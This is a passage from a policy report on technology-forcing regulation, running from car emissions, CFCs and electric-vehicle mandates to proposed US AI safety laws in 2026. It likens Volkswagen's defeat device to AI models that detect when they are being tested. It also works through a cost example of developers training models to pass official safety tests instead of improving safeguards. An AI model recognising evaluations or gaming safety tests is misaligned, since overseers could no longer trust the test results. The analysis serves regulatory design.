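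Later reviews have found less of a pattern. The EPA (2014) published four case studies of its own rules and said they were too few to support broad conclusions about its forecasts. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and could not determine whether costs were generally above or below the forecast.

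Fraas and colleagues found that companies complied in unexpected ways in 10 of the 13 cases. A regulator can therefore correctly predict that companies will manage to comply while misjudging how they will do it. The EPA had expected most car plants to install expensive equipment to control paint fumes, but carmakers mostly reformulated the paint. Some water systems removed arsenic with an iron-based material that was still in pilot tests when the EPA wrote its rule.

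### Simpson's objections

Simpson doubts that the surveys show any bias. A forecast can be right on average and still be too high most of the time. If nine rules cost $5 million each and a tenth costs $55 million, the average is $10 million. A regulator who forecast $10 million for every rule would overestimate nine of the ten costs but get the total right.

Ratios mislead in a similar way. In one of his examples, a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the regulator forecasts 100. The forecast is unbiased, but the ratio of forecast to actual cost is 2 if the rule costs 50 and 0.67 if it costs 150, which averages 1.33. Someone who reported only the average ratio would conclude that regulators overestimate costs by a third.

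He then ran a regression of later costs on forecasts. Unbiased forecasts should give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. He got a slope of 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and an intercept close enough to 0 that he could not reject the hypothesis of no bias. But he found only 18 rules with usable figures. Just one came from the EPA, and eight came from the Netherlands, where forecasts were unusually accurate. A small convenience sample like this is poor evidence that American forecasts are unbiased, as he largely concedes. His more useful finding is that individual forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times as much.

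None of these studies measures whether requirements make compliance cheaper. Costs can be lower than forecast because of an invention companies would have made anyway, and Harrington and colleagues warn against treating innovation after a rule as proof that the rule caused it. They also point out that industry protests can delay a rule for years while someone finds a cheaper method. The original forecast then looks like scaremongering, although it might have been about right if the rule had taken effect at once. But delay does not always lower costs. The EPA's vehicle inspection programme started well after its 1992 deadline and still cost substantially more than forecast.

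### Famous successes and forgotten failures

The rules that researchers study are not a random sample. Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for cases, but could find no detailed evidence on several of the rules the experts recommended. Market-based rules made up almost a third of the sample, although they are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Economists like such rules, and permit prices make their costs easy to observe.

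Technology forcing has its own selection problem, since the catalytic converter is famous partly because it worked. If nobody can meet a rule, the government will usually weaken it before anyone complies, so there is no actual compliance cost to compare with the forecast.

OSHA's 1978 limit on lead in workplace air shows how a technology-forcing rule can fail. The agency assumed that smelters would adopt new processes, but the only American smelter to use one of them, the Bergsoe process, went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another process stayed "on the horizon". Employers relied instead on respirators, which had been a helpful fallback under the vinyl chloride rule but here let smelters avoid the engineering changes OSHA wanted. Several years later, the air in their plants still contained high levels of lead.

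The second failure was the requirement in American biofuel rules, following a 2007 law, for cellulosic ethanol, a fuel made from grasses and farm waste. Producers never managed to make it on a commercial scale. According to Fraas and colleagues, the EPA had to revise its targets, which disrupted the market in compliance credits, and fuel companies used more biodiesel and imported sugarcane ethanol instead.

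### California's zero-emission vehicle mandate

California's mandate for zero-emission vehicles is harder to classify. In January 1990 General Motors showed a prototype electric car, the Impact. That September the California Air Resources Board required the seven largest carmakers to make 2 percent of the new cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, 5 percent by 2001 and 10 percent by 2003.

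The carmakers said batteries were too heavy and expensive, and a panel of experts agreed that better ones would not be ready for 1998. In 1996 the board dropped the targets for 1998 and 2001 in return for the carmakers' promise to put some electric cars on the road. General Motors built about 1,100 of its EV1, a production version of the Impact, then took back and crushed most of them. After carmakers sued, the board revised the rule again in 2003 to let them meet most of it with hybrids and very clean petrol cars. In 2004 it would have been reasonable to call the mandate a failure.

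Plug-in cars, including hybrids that also run on petrol, passed 10 percent of new sales in California around 2021. By then the board had tightened the mandate again, and in 2022 it required all new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrid by 2035. California needs a federal waiver to enforce such rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution cancelling the waiver for the 2035 rule, and California sued the same day.

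California's sales mandate deserves little credit for the lithium-ion battery. Sony began selling lithium-ion cells in 1991 for consumer electronics, and makers of laptops and phones paid for much of the early improvement. Tesla powered its first car, in 2008, with thousands of small cells like those in laptops. Much of the later fall in battery prices came from production in Asia, especially in China, which subsidised electric cars heavily and adopted its own sales mandate, partly modelled on California's.

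California's mandate more plausibly kept companies interested in electric cars while nobody could sell them at a profit. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla made about $68 million by selling California compliance credits to other carmakers. It reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million, so it would have lost money without the credits. The mandate therefore probably brought the electric-car market forward, but it is impossible to say by how much. It also shows the limits of a deadline, since the 1990 timetable depended on a battery that came mostly from another industry.

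### The cases compared

| Case | Known technical route at the start | Measurable target | Outside suppliers | Deadline hard to move | Time to compliance | Change in unit cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 car emission limits | Catalysts for two pollutants, little for nitrogen oxides | Yes | Yes | Partly | About 10 years, 24 for nitrogen oxides | Unclear | Worse fuel economy at first |
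| Airbags | Prototypes | Poor test dummy at first | Yes, with few orders | No | About 20 years for any passive restraint | Unclear | Deaths of children and small adults |
| Fuel economy | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Partly | 27.5 mpg planned for 1985, restored in 1990 | Unclear | Weaker standard for light trucks, disputed crash deaths |
| Scrubbers | Yes, but unreliable | Yes | Yes | Yes for new plants | Applied to new plants from 1971 | Rose, then halved in 20 years | Less work on coal cleaning |
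| CFCs | For aerosols; mostly on paper for cooling | Yes | Partly | Yes; governments brought it forward | 9 years in industrial countries | Main types cheaper than first forecast | HFCs warm the climate |
| Vinyl chloride | Not for 1 ppm | Yes | A competitor licensed its process | Yes, with respirators as a fallback | Key process within a year | About a quarter of forecast | Uncomfortable respirators |
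| Zero-emission vehicles | Yes, with poor batteries | Yes | Yes, mainly serving electronics | No | 10 percent about 18 years late | Large fall, mostly for other reasons | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Mostly | Partly; standards unfinished | Unclear | Partly | Too early to say | Unknown | Exempts many older systems |
| AI developers' promises | Only for lower levels | Ambiguous tests | Mostly none | No | 20 months for Anthropic's classifiers | Computing fell nearly 30-fold in a year | Some harmless requests refused |

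In all the clearer successes (car emissions, scrubbers, CFCs and vinyl chloride), regulators could measure what they wanted to reduce. In each case, a company also stood to profit from a solution, whether a catalyst maker, a scrubber supplier, DuPont or Goodrich. Where regulators lacked a good test, as with airbags and the AI Act's high-risk duties, they had to delay or revise the rule while someone developed a test.

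An immovable deadline does not seem to be necessary for technology-forcing regulation to work. Catalyst makers still had customers while the final emission limits were delayed, but delays to the airbag rule and the zero-emission mandate left suppliers with hardly any. This fits Gerard and Lave's account of the two American car rules, and it suggests that a government that has to postpone a final target should keep an interim one strict enough for suppliers to sell some of the new equipment.

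A known technical route helps, but the vinyl chloride manufacturers succeeded without a proven one, while smelters and ethanol producers failed even though engineers had promising ideas. How far an idea is from working at scale may matter more, but a regulator can rarely judge that well in advance. If the idea needs a breakthrough from another industry, as the electric car did, a rule can create demand for the breakthrough but has little influence over when it arrives.

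These conclusions are tentative because the table has only nine cases, each with several possible explanations, and anyone who already knows how the cases turned out can find conditions that fit. The comparison gives reasons to expect trouble when a condition is missing, but it cannot show how often forcing works.

### Volkswagen and the gap between test and road

Many of the side effects in the table, such as the warming from HFCs and the deaths from airbags, involved something the rule did not measure. These were oversights or compromises, but a company can also deliberately exploit what a rule does not measure.

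In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a defeat device, software that turned a diesel car's emission controls up during official tests and down on the road. The software detected a test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

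In its 2017 plea agreement with the US government, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel that met the US emissions limit and still attracted enough buyers. Technology-forcing rules are meant to put companies in this position. Volkswagen could have spent more on the car, sold a less attractive one or stayed out of the market. Instead it cheated, and the only innovation the limit forced was a way to pass the test.

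Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official emissions test for years while exceeding the limit on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limit, while a BMW mostly met it, so the limit was achievable, at least in a large and expensive car. Volkswagen was not the first manufacturer to cheat on emissions tests. In 1998, seven makers of diesel truck engines settled similar charges with the US government.

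A fixed, published test makes a rule predictable, but it also lets a company design its product to recognise the test. AI models that can detect when they are being tested raise the same problem. The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in September 2017. To give carmakers time to adapt, it at first let cars on the road emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

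## Economic theory of induced innovation and the timing of mandates

Requirements sometimes made protection cheaper in the historical cases, but a government cannot work out from nine cases when to impose one. Knowing why companies research one thing and not another helps with that decision. Economists study this as induced innovation, in which prices, market size or regulation steer invention towards using less of whatever has become costly.

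### Prices, market size and past knowledge

The idea of induced innovation comes from the British economist John Hicks, who argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, people invent ways to use less of it. He called such inventions "induced" and the rest "autonomous". A reviewer in The Spectator (1933) found this classification "new and illuminating".

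A pollution limit encourages invention much as a higher wage does. A factory that used to release its waste for free now has to pay to deal with it, so it gains from any invention that lowers that cost.

Price is only one influence, though. The economist Daron Acemoglu later developed a theory of directed technical change, in which market size and past knowledge also steer research. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied it to climate policy. In their model, researchers choose in each period whether to improve a clean technology or a dirty one. They compare the profits they can expect:

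profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = success ratio × (price ratio)^(1/(1−α)) × employment ratio × productivity ratio

Each ratio is clean over dirty, and α is a constant set at one-third. The price ratio favours whichever technology is behind, because its output is more expensive. The other two usually favour the technology that is ahead, because more workers use its machines, so an improvement has a larger market, and because a researcher who improves one of its machines starts from a better machine.

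The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between clean and dirty products when relative prices change. If research is equally likely to succeed in both, and leaving out a smaller term for research in the current period, the formula reduces to:

profit ratio ≈ (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^((1−α)(ε−1))

If a clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, the relative profitability of clean research depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between their products. With ε = 3, clean research is about 40 percent as profitable as dirty research. With ε = 10, the figure is less than 2 percent, because nearly everyone buys the better product. When ε is below 1, the two products are complements, and research flows to the technology that is behind.

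### How delay entrenches the dirty technology

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the dirty technology starts well ahead of the clean one and that the two are substitutes. Without a policy, all research then goes into the dirty technology. Its lead grows, and pollution rises until the environment passes a point of no return.

A temporary subsidy for clean research can prevent this if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment is still in good enough condition. Once the clean technology is far enough ahead, researchers choose to work on it without the subsidy. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, the government has to intervene permanently. If the two are complements, only an end to economic growth prevents the disaster.

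Delay adds pollution and lets the dirty technology pull further ahead, so the economy needs longer to catch up after the switch. The researchers measure this as the time output takes to grow as much as it would have in one five-year period without the policy. With their growth assumptions and ε = 3, their formula gives three five-year periods if the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one when the policy starts, and five if it is a quarter as productive.

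They also calculated how much a delay would cost, as a permanent percentage cut in consumption:

| Delay | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| 20 years | 13.37 | 0.73 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| 30 years | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the calculation reduces the weight of future welfare. A ten-year delay reduces welfare about 200 times as much in the worst case as in the mildest. In the mildest case, the best policy does not move research to clean technology until around year 50, so waiting a decade hardly matters. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about delay, but how much to worry depends on two numbers that economists dispute.

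The argument fits protection that replaces a dirty technology better than protection that is added to it. An electric car competes with a petrol car, so each improvement to petrol engines makes electric cars harder to sell. A scrubber is fitted to a coal plant, so more coal plants mean more potential customers for scrubbers. Delay entrenches the dirty technology in both cases, but it discourages research on add-ons much less.

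### Evidence from car patents

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory on 3,412 companies and individual patent holders between 1986 and 2005. It counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, which screens out the least valuable ones. Patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles counted as clean, and patents on combustion engines as dirty.

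Every company faces roughly the same world oil price, but fuel taxes differ between countries, and a company that depends on the American market feels American taxes most. The researchers therefore gave each company its own fuel price, weighting countries by where it had patented before the study period. They then estimated how its patenting changed in the following year:

| Increase of 10 percent in | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
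|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +10% | −6% |
| Other companies' clean knowledge nearby | +2.7% | −0.9% |
| Other companies' dirty knowledge nearby | −1.7% | +1.5% |
| The company's own past clean patents | +3.1% | No clear effect |
| The company's own past dirty patents | +1.4% | +5.6% |

The first row supports Hicks, and the others support Acemoglu's point about past knowledge. Experience with combustion engines did not completely keep companies out of clean technology, since companies with more of it also had slightly more clean patents, but they had far more dirty ones.

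The researchers simulated when the world's stock of clean car patents would overtake the stock of dirty ones. With fuel prices at their 2005 level, this would happen well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent increase in fuel prices would bring the date forward to 2020.

The effect on dirty patents is more consistent than the effect on clean patents, which disappeared in some alternative statistical models, including one that began in 1991. The effect on clean patents was also less than half as large when the researchers used fuel taxes instead of fuel prices, although they expected a smaller effect because drivers respond to the full price.

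An index of emission rules had no significant effect on either kind of patent. This is weak evidence against mandates, because the index measured limits on tailpipe pollutants. A carmaker could meet those limits with a better catalyst, so they gave it little reason to develop an electric car.

### The Porter hypotheses and diverted research

Economists divide the Porter hypothesis, which the business economist Michael Porter proposed in the 1990s, into two versions. The weak version is that regulation leads companies to invent more of what they need to comply. The strong version is that these inventions also repay the whole cost of complying.

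The weak version has good support. Patents rose after the rules on car emissions, scrubbers and CFCs. Lee and colleagues also cite two studies that found more environmental patents in industries that spent more on pollution control, but they claim support only for a "narrow" version, in which certain types of regulation stimulate innovation.

The strong version holds only if companies were missing profitable improvements until a rule made them look. This does happen. Some electronics companies, for example, saved money by no longer cleaning their circuit boards. Porter also argued that a country that regulates early gives its companies a lead when other countries follow. This is more plausible for a large market like the United States than for a small one, because other countries are more likely to follow a large market.

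A well-known 1995 review found that environmental rules did not seem to have harmed American manufacturers' competitiveness, and Porter's supporters cite this as evidence for his view. The economists Palmer, Oates and Portney replied that little harm should have been expected, since compliance was only a small part of companies' costs and other rich countries had similar rules. Their explanation is simpler because it does not require inventions that paid for themselves. The strong version of Porter's hypothesis is probably true of some companies under some rules, but a government should not rely on it.

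Even the weak version faces the further objection that a count of new catalyst patents leaves out what the company gave up to get them, such as research on brakes or fuel economy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether carmakers cut other research to pay for emission control.

In Aghion and colleagues' data, the average firm had 0.081 clean and 0.227 dirty patents a year. A 10 percent rise in the fuel price would therefore add about 0.008 clean patents and remove about 0.013 dirty ones. By 2005 clean patents had become more common, so the gain and loss would have been about equal. Higher fuel prices seem mainly to have moved research from dirty engines to clean ones.

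How much society loses depends on which research the company abandons. Society loses little if that research would have made polluting engines more attractive, but a good deal if the same engineers would have developed a better treatment for burns.

### Learning from research and learning from use

Even when a requirement can bring costs down, governments should not always impose it early. Goulder and Mathai (2000) showed in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* that the best timing depends on how companies learn. When knowledge comes from research, some of the cuts in emissions should move from the present to the future, when they will be cheaper. When it comes from practice (learning by doing), the effect on timing is "analytically ambiguous". The prospect of cheaper cuts favours waiting, but cuts will become cheaper only if somebody makes some now.

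An invented example shows both effects. A country must cut 10 units of pollution over two years, and each year's cost is the square of the amount cut. Learning can halve the second year's cost.

| How companies learn | Best cut in year 1 | Best cut in year 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| From research alone | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |
| From practice, if they cut at least 4 in year 1 | 4 | 6 | 34 |
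| From practice, if they cut at least 6 in year 1 | 6 | 4 | 44 |

Learning by doing justifies larger early cuts only when companies need a lot of practice. If a small trial teaches them enough, the country should still make most of its cuts later.

In Goulder and Mathai's simulations, induced innovation had very little effect on the timing of emissions cuts. It could reduce costs a great deal if the government had a fixed target, but usually much less if the government weighed costs against benefits. *Environmental Policy in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* (2016) estimates a similarly modest effect for the United States, where induced innovation would reduce the welfare cost of an environmental tax reform by 12 percent.

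Goulder's *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy* surveyed climate policy models that include induced innovation and found that, in all of them, some emissions cuts should begin at once to get technological change started. Beyond that, the models differed on how induced innovation affects the timing of cuts. Costs fell most when the government announced its policy in advance.

### The value of waiting and irreversible harm

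A government that waits may also learn whether it needs the protection. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open "option value". Suppose equipment costs 100 and has no resale value. There is a 50% chance that the danger is real, in which case the equipment prevents harm worth 240. Otherwise, there is no danger.

Suppose protective equipment costs 100 and prevents harm worth 240 if a danger is real, and the chance that it is real is ½. If the government requires the equipment now, the expected gain is ½ × 240 − 100 = 20. Suppose also that a year of research will settle whether the danger is real, and that a year without protection does harm worth 30 if it is. A government that waits will buy the equipment only if the danger is real, so its expected gain is ½ × (240 − 30 − 100) = 55. The option to wait is therefore worth 55 − 20 = 35.

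This holds only if the research settles the question within the year and the wait doesn't do too much harm. In this example, the government should act now if a year's delay would do harm worth more than 100. Irreversibility is a reason for caution about both the mandate and the delay, because companies can't recover money spent on unnecessary equipment and no one can undo a death or an extinction. The better choice depends on which loss is larger and more likely.

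### When a mandate beats waiting

Another invented example shows how much a mandate has to speed up progress. A safeguard prevents harm worth 60 a year and initially costs 100 a year. Without a mandate, research elsewhere reduces the cost by 10 percent a year. A mandate makes the cost fall faster.

| Year | Cost falling 10% a year | Cost falling 12% a year | Cost falling 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
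| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 88 | 75 |
| 3 | 81 | 77 | 56 |
| 4 | 73 | 68 | 42 |
| 5 | 66 | 60 | 32 |
| 6 | 59 | 53 | 24 |
| Total | 469 | 446 | 329 |

A government that waits adopts the safeguard in year 6, when the cost first drops below 60, and has a net gain of about 1. A government that requires the safeguard from the start prevents harm worth 360 over the six years. It has a net gain of about 31 if the mandate makes the cost fall by 25 percent a year, but a net loss of about 86 if the cost falls by 12 percent a year. The two policies do equally well if the cost under the mandate falls by about 21 percent a year, roughly twice the rate without a mandate.

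That threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost at which a mandate matches waiting |
|---|---|
| Six years, no discounting | 21% |
| Twelve years, no discounting | 14% |
| Six years, discounted at 5% a year | 23% |
| Six years, with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster worth 20,000 | 13% |

A longer horizon strengthens the case for an early mandate, because the losses come early and the savings continue. Discounting weakens the case by giving the later savings less weight. The 14 percent threshold assumes that a government that waits never gets the faster progress. If its later mandate speeds up progress just as much, the threshold is about 15 percent.

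The chance of disaster adds 20 a year to the expected harm, so the safeguard is worth 80 a year and even a patient government would adopt it in year 4. If the chance is 1 in 500, the safeguard is worth 100 a year, and the government should require it immediately, even if the mandate doesn't lower the safeguard's cost. For rare disasters, few people could say with confidence which of these two probabilities is closer to the truth, yet the choice between them can determine when the government should require the safeguard.

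The example also assumes that faster progress costs nothing. With progress at 25 percent a year, the mandate beats waiting by about 30, so it is worthwhile only if the extra research costs less than that, including the value of the work the researchers would otherwise have done.

### Deadlines that companies believe

A mandate with a later deadline can be much better than either an immediate mandate or none. Suppose the government announces a mandate in year 1 but enforces it only from year 3, and companies' research reduces the cost by 25 percent a year from the announcement. The government avoids the two most expensive years and gains about 86, compared with 31 for an immediate mandate. Even if the cost falls by only 12 percent a year, a mandate that takes effect in year 5 gains about 7, which is better than waiting.

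Announcing a mandate in advance works only if companies can learn to make the safeguard cheaper before they have to comply. If they learn mainly by using it, the announcement achieves little, and some companies have to start using it while it is still expensive. The government can limit that expense by starting with part of the market, as the EPA did when it introduced catalysts in California first.

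A deadline encourages research only if companies think it is likely enough to hold. Suppose a company can spend 30 on research that will save it 50 if the rule takes effect and nothing if the government grants relief. The research is worth doing only if the company thinks the rule has more than a 60 percent chance of surviving. If most companies doubt it, they do little research, the cost of complying stays high, and the government has a good reason to grant the relief they expected. A company may also hold back on research because its own success would make the rule harder to escape, as in Yao's model of the car industry.

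Lee and colleagues found a sign of this in their patent data. Between 1978 and 1981, higher compliance costs were associated with slightly fewer emission patents, and they suggest that the delay Congress granted in 1977 may explain it. The result is only weakly significant, and patenting had been falling since about 1975. The researchers also think companies may already have developed the three-way catalyst by then, leaving less to invent.

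A government that commits irrevocably to a deadline gives up the option value of waiting, and it may have to enforce the rule after learning that the danger was small. It can keep some of the benefits of both commitment and flexibility by stating in advance what evidence would change the deadline. Evidence about the danger is a safer basis for relief than evidence about compliance costs, because companies can influence their own costs by doing less research.

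### Mandates, taxes, subsidies and prizes

A mandate is only one way to encourage research, and the alternatives reward different things:

| Instrument | What a company gains from research | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Cheaper compliance, but nothing for exceeding the requirement | Companies may have to spend more than the harm is worth |
| Tax on harm | Less tax for every reduction in harm | Officials must be able to measure the harm |
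| Research subsidy | Cheaper research, whether or not it succeeds | Officials must choose what to fund, and nobody has to use the result |
| Prize or promised purchase | A payment if the research succeeds | Officials must define success in advance |

Economists often prefer taxes because a taxed company gains from each further improvement, as power companies did under sulfur trading but not under the 1979 scrubber rule. A tax also spares companies from installing protection that costs more than it is worth. In the example above, a company facing a tax of 60 a year would pay it until the safeguard cost less than 60.

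But for the same reason, a tax can be a weaker incentive for research while the safeguard is still expensive. If an invention cuts the safeguard's annual cost from 100 to 50, a company under a mandate saves 50 a year, while a company paying a tax of 60 saves only 10. An invention that cuts the cost from 100 to 80 saves the taxed company nothing, although it may be a necessary step towards a cheap safeguard. The mandate rewards invention more, but companies must pay the full 100 until someone lowers the cost.

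A tax on damage also does little to prevent a disaster that might happen once in centuries. The company may never have to pay, and if the disaster happens, the damage may exceed everything the company owns. The government would have to tax the risk instead, but it can seldom measure risk as easily as tons of sulfur dioxide.

Subsidies address a separate problem, which is that an inventor's discoveries also help competitors. Companies therefore do less research than would be best for society, even when a tax or mandate makes them pay for the harm they cause. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend combining a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. In one of their calculations, a government that used only the tax would have to set it 40 times higher at the start. Doing without the subsidy reduced welfare by the equivalent of 1.02 to 3.15 percent of consumption. Goulder also concluded that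 the cheapest approach combines support for technology with a policy that reduces emissions.

The evidence for subsidies is less encouraging than the theory. Aghion and colleagues found that public research spending had no significant effect on clean car patents, though it was associated with more patents on fuel-efficient combustion engines. This roughly matches what governments funded, since most of the money went to energy efficiency. Federal scrubber research before 1970 shows another weakness of subsidies, because nobody had to buy the resulting technology.

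Prizes and promised purchases create customers without forcing anyone to comply. Lee and colleagues cite a 1983 American law that gave companies incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases, after which development increased. They also cite an increase in clinical trials of new vaccines after health agencies adopted policies that raised the expected return on developing them. But patients and doctors want a drug that works, whereas a company that gains nothing from a safeguard may not use it even after someone has won a prize for developing it. Prizes are therefore most useful for producing the first working version, and a mandate or tax is still necessary to get companies to use it.

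## Whether binding AI safety mandates would redirect developers' research

A mandate gives a company a reason to do new research only if the company cannot comply by carrying on as before. As of the start of December 2026, American law gives frontier developers little such reason. State laws mostly require them to write down how they manage severe risks, publish the document and follow it. Members of Congress have proposed stricter duties, but none has become law.

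### American law in December 2026

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. All three require developers to assess the dangers of their models, take measures against them and publish a safety framework, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. The main duties in SB 53 and RAISE apply to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

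Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they used it. Earlier versions of SB 53 and RAISE also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement amid industry opposition. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be capable of a full shutdown of their models. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes a shutdown requirement.

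Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to go further. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (August 2026), ARI claimed that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. This is roughly right about American statutes, because the state laws let each developer decide what its framework should contain. But it is too broad as a claim about all law, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risks they find, and ordinary negligence law requires reasonable care, though courts apply it only after someone has been hurt.

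The part about proposals was out of date within weeks. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 10 November, two House members introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A company could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

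ARI also reported that in June the Trump administration had restricted Anthropic's Mythos models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and called the result a "de facto" licensing scheme. CSIS confirms the restrictions on Anthropic, reporting that on 12 June the government used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using Mythos and a related model, Fable. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The request to OpenAI was not legally binding, although a company that wants the government's goodwill may treat it as if it were.

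Ad hoc intervention of this kind can delay a release, but it gives researchers little to work towards. ARI complains that officials act on "unspecified criteria". A developer that does not know why the government held back a model cannot tell whether a better filter, stronger security or talking to officials would get it released.

### Duties to disclose, to undergo audits and to reach a result

The bills in Congress fall into two groups. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, resembles the state laws. Developers would publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verifiers (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Other bills would let officials judge the systems themselves. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company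 to slow or shut down a system after an incident.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow its own safety framework, report incidents | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | The same, with outside evaluation | Disclosure and audit |
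| FRONTIER Act | In committee, under revision | The same kind of duties, set federally | Disclosure and audit |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Keep the ability to shut systems down | One specific result |
| American AI Security Act | In committee | Carry out NSA recommendations before release | Result, judged case by case |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Meet a duty of care | Result, judged case by case |

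Disclosure requirements can expose a careless company to shame or warn its customers, but the company can comply without making its models any safer. If it must also follow the safety framework it publishes, it has a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to breach and a promise to stop training under stated conditions may later force it to stop or break the law.

Audits make promises harder to ignore, but an audit's effect depends largely on what the auditor checks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, distinguishes between checking whether a developer follows its framework and judging whether the framework is good enough. Only the second kind of review can force a company to develop something new, and ARI would never let private auditors do it.

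A duty to reach a result comes closest to the car emission limits of 1970, but neither the Senate draft nor the NSA bill is reported to contain a measurable limit like grams per mile. Officials would decide what counts as safe when a model arrives. They could then respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but a company couldn't start research three years ahead to meet a recommendation it hadn't yet received.

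A mandate's effect also depends on what it covers. The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

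Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan laws but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain.

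### Where the money would go

Suppose Congress required developers to ensure that, by 2029, their frontier models gave useful help with a biological weapon in no more than 1 of every 10,000 attempts by experts. Developers would spend money in response, but only some of it would go to safety research.

Under a binding mandate, developers would put some of their research into making safeguards cheaper, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. That precedent is the strongest reason to expect a mandate to redirect research. But Anthropic developed its classifiers without a law requiring them, so a mandate would have its largest effect on companies that screen little or not at all.

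Developers would also spend some money on passing the official test rather than on making their models safer. Suppose a better safeguard costs $40 million, training a model to do well on the test questions costs $5 million, and getting caught doing so costs another $70 million. Cheating is then cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below 50 percent (5 + 0.5 × 70 = 40). A regulator can raise that chance by keeping its questions secret, changing them often and testing models after release.

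It can also raise the penalty. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft the FRONTIER Act grew out of set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and required audits every six months. One violation that lasted from one audit to the next could cost about $180 million. That would badly hurt a company near the draft's revenue threshold of $500 million, but it is less than 1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. Some carmakers paid fuel-economy fines for years because the fines cost less than complying.

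Paperwork would take a smaller share of the money but possibly a larger share of engineers' limited attention. Lawyers can write much of a safety framework, but an auditor will also want to question the engineers who built the safeguards. If a mandate requires a result, those engineers at least have a reason to improve the safeguards as well as describe them.

Relocation is a weaker threat than companies may suggest. If a rule covers every model sold in the United States, a company that moves its head office abroad must still follow the rule to sell to Americans. The company might still move risky training abroad or launch a model elsewhere first. The rule would be harder to apply to foreign developers that release their models' parameters for anyone to download, since users can run these models without buying anything from the developer. A separate House bill would keep Chinese models of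 this kind off government devices, but private companies could still use them.

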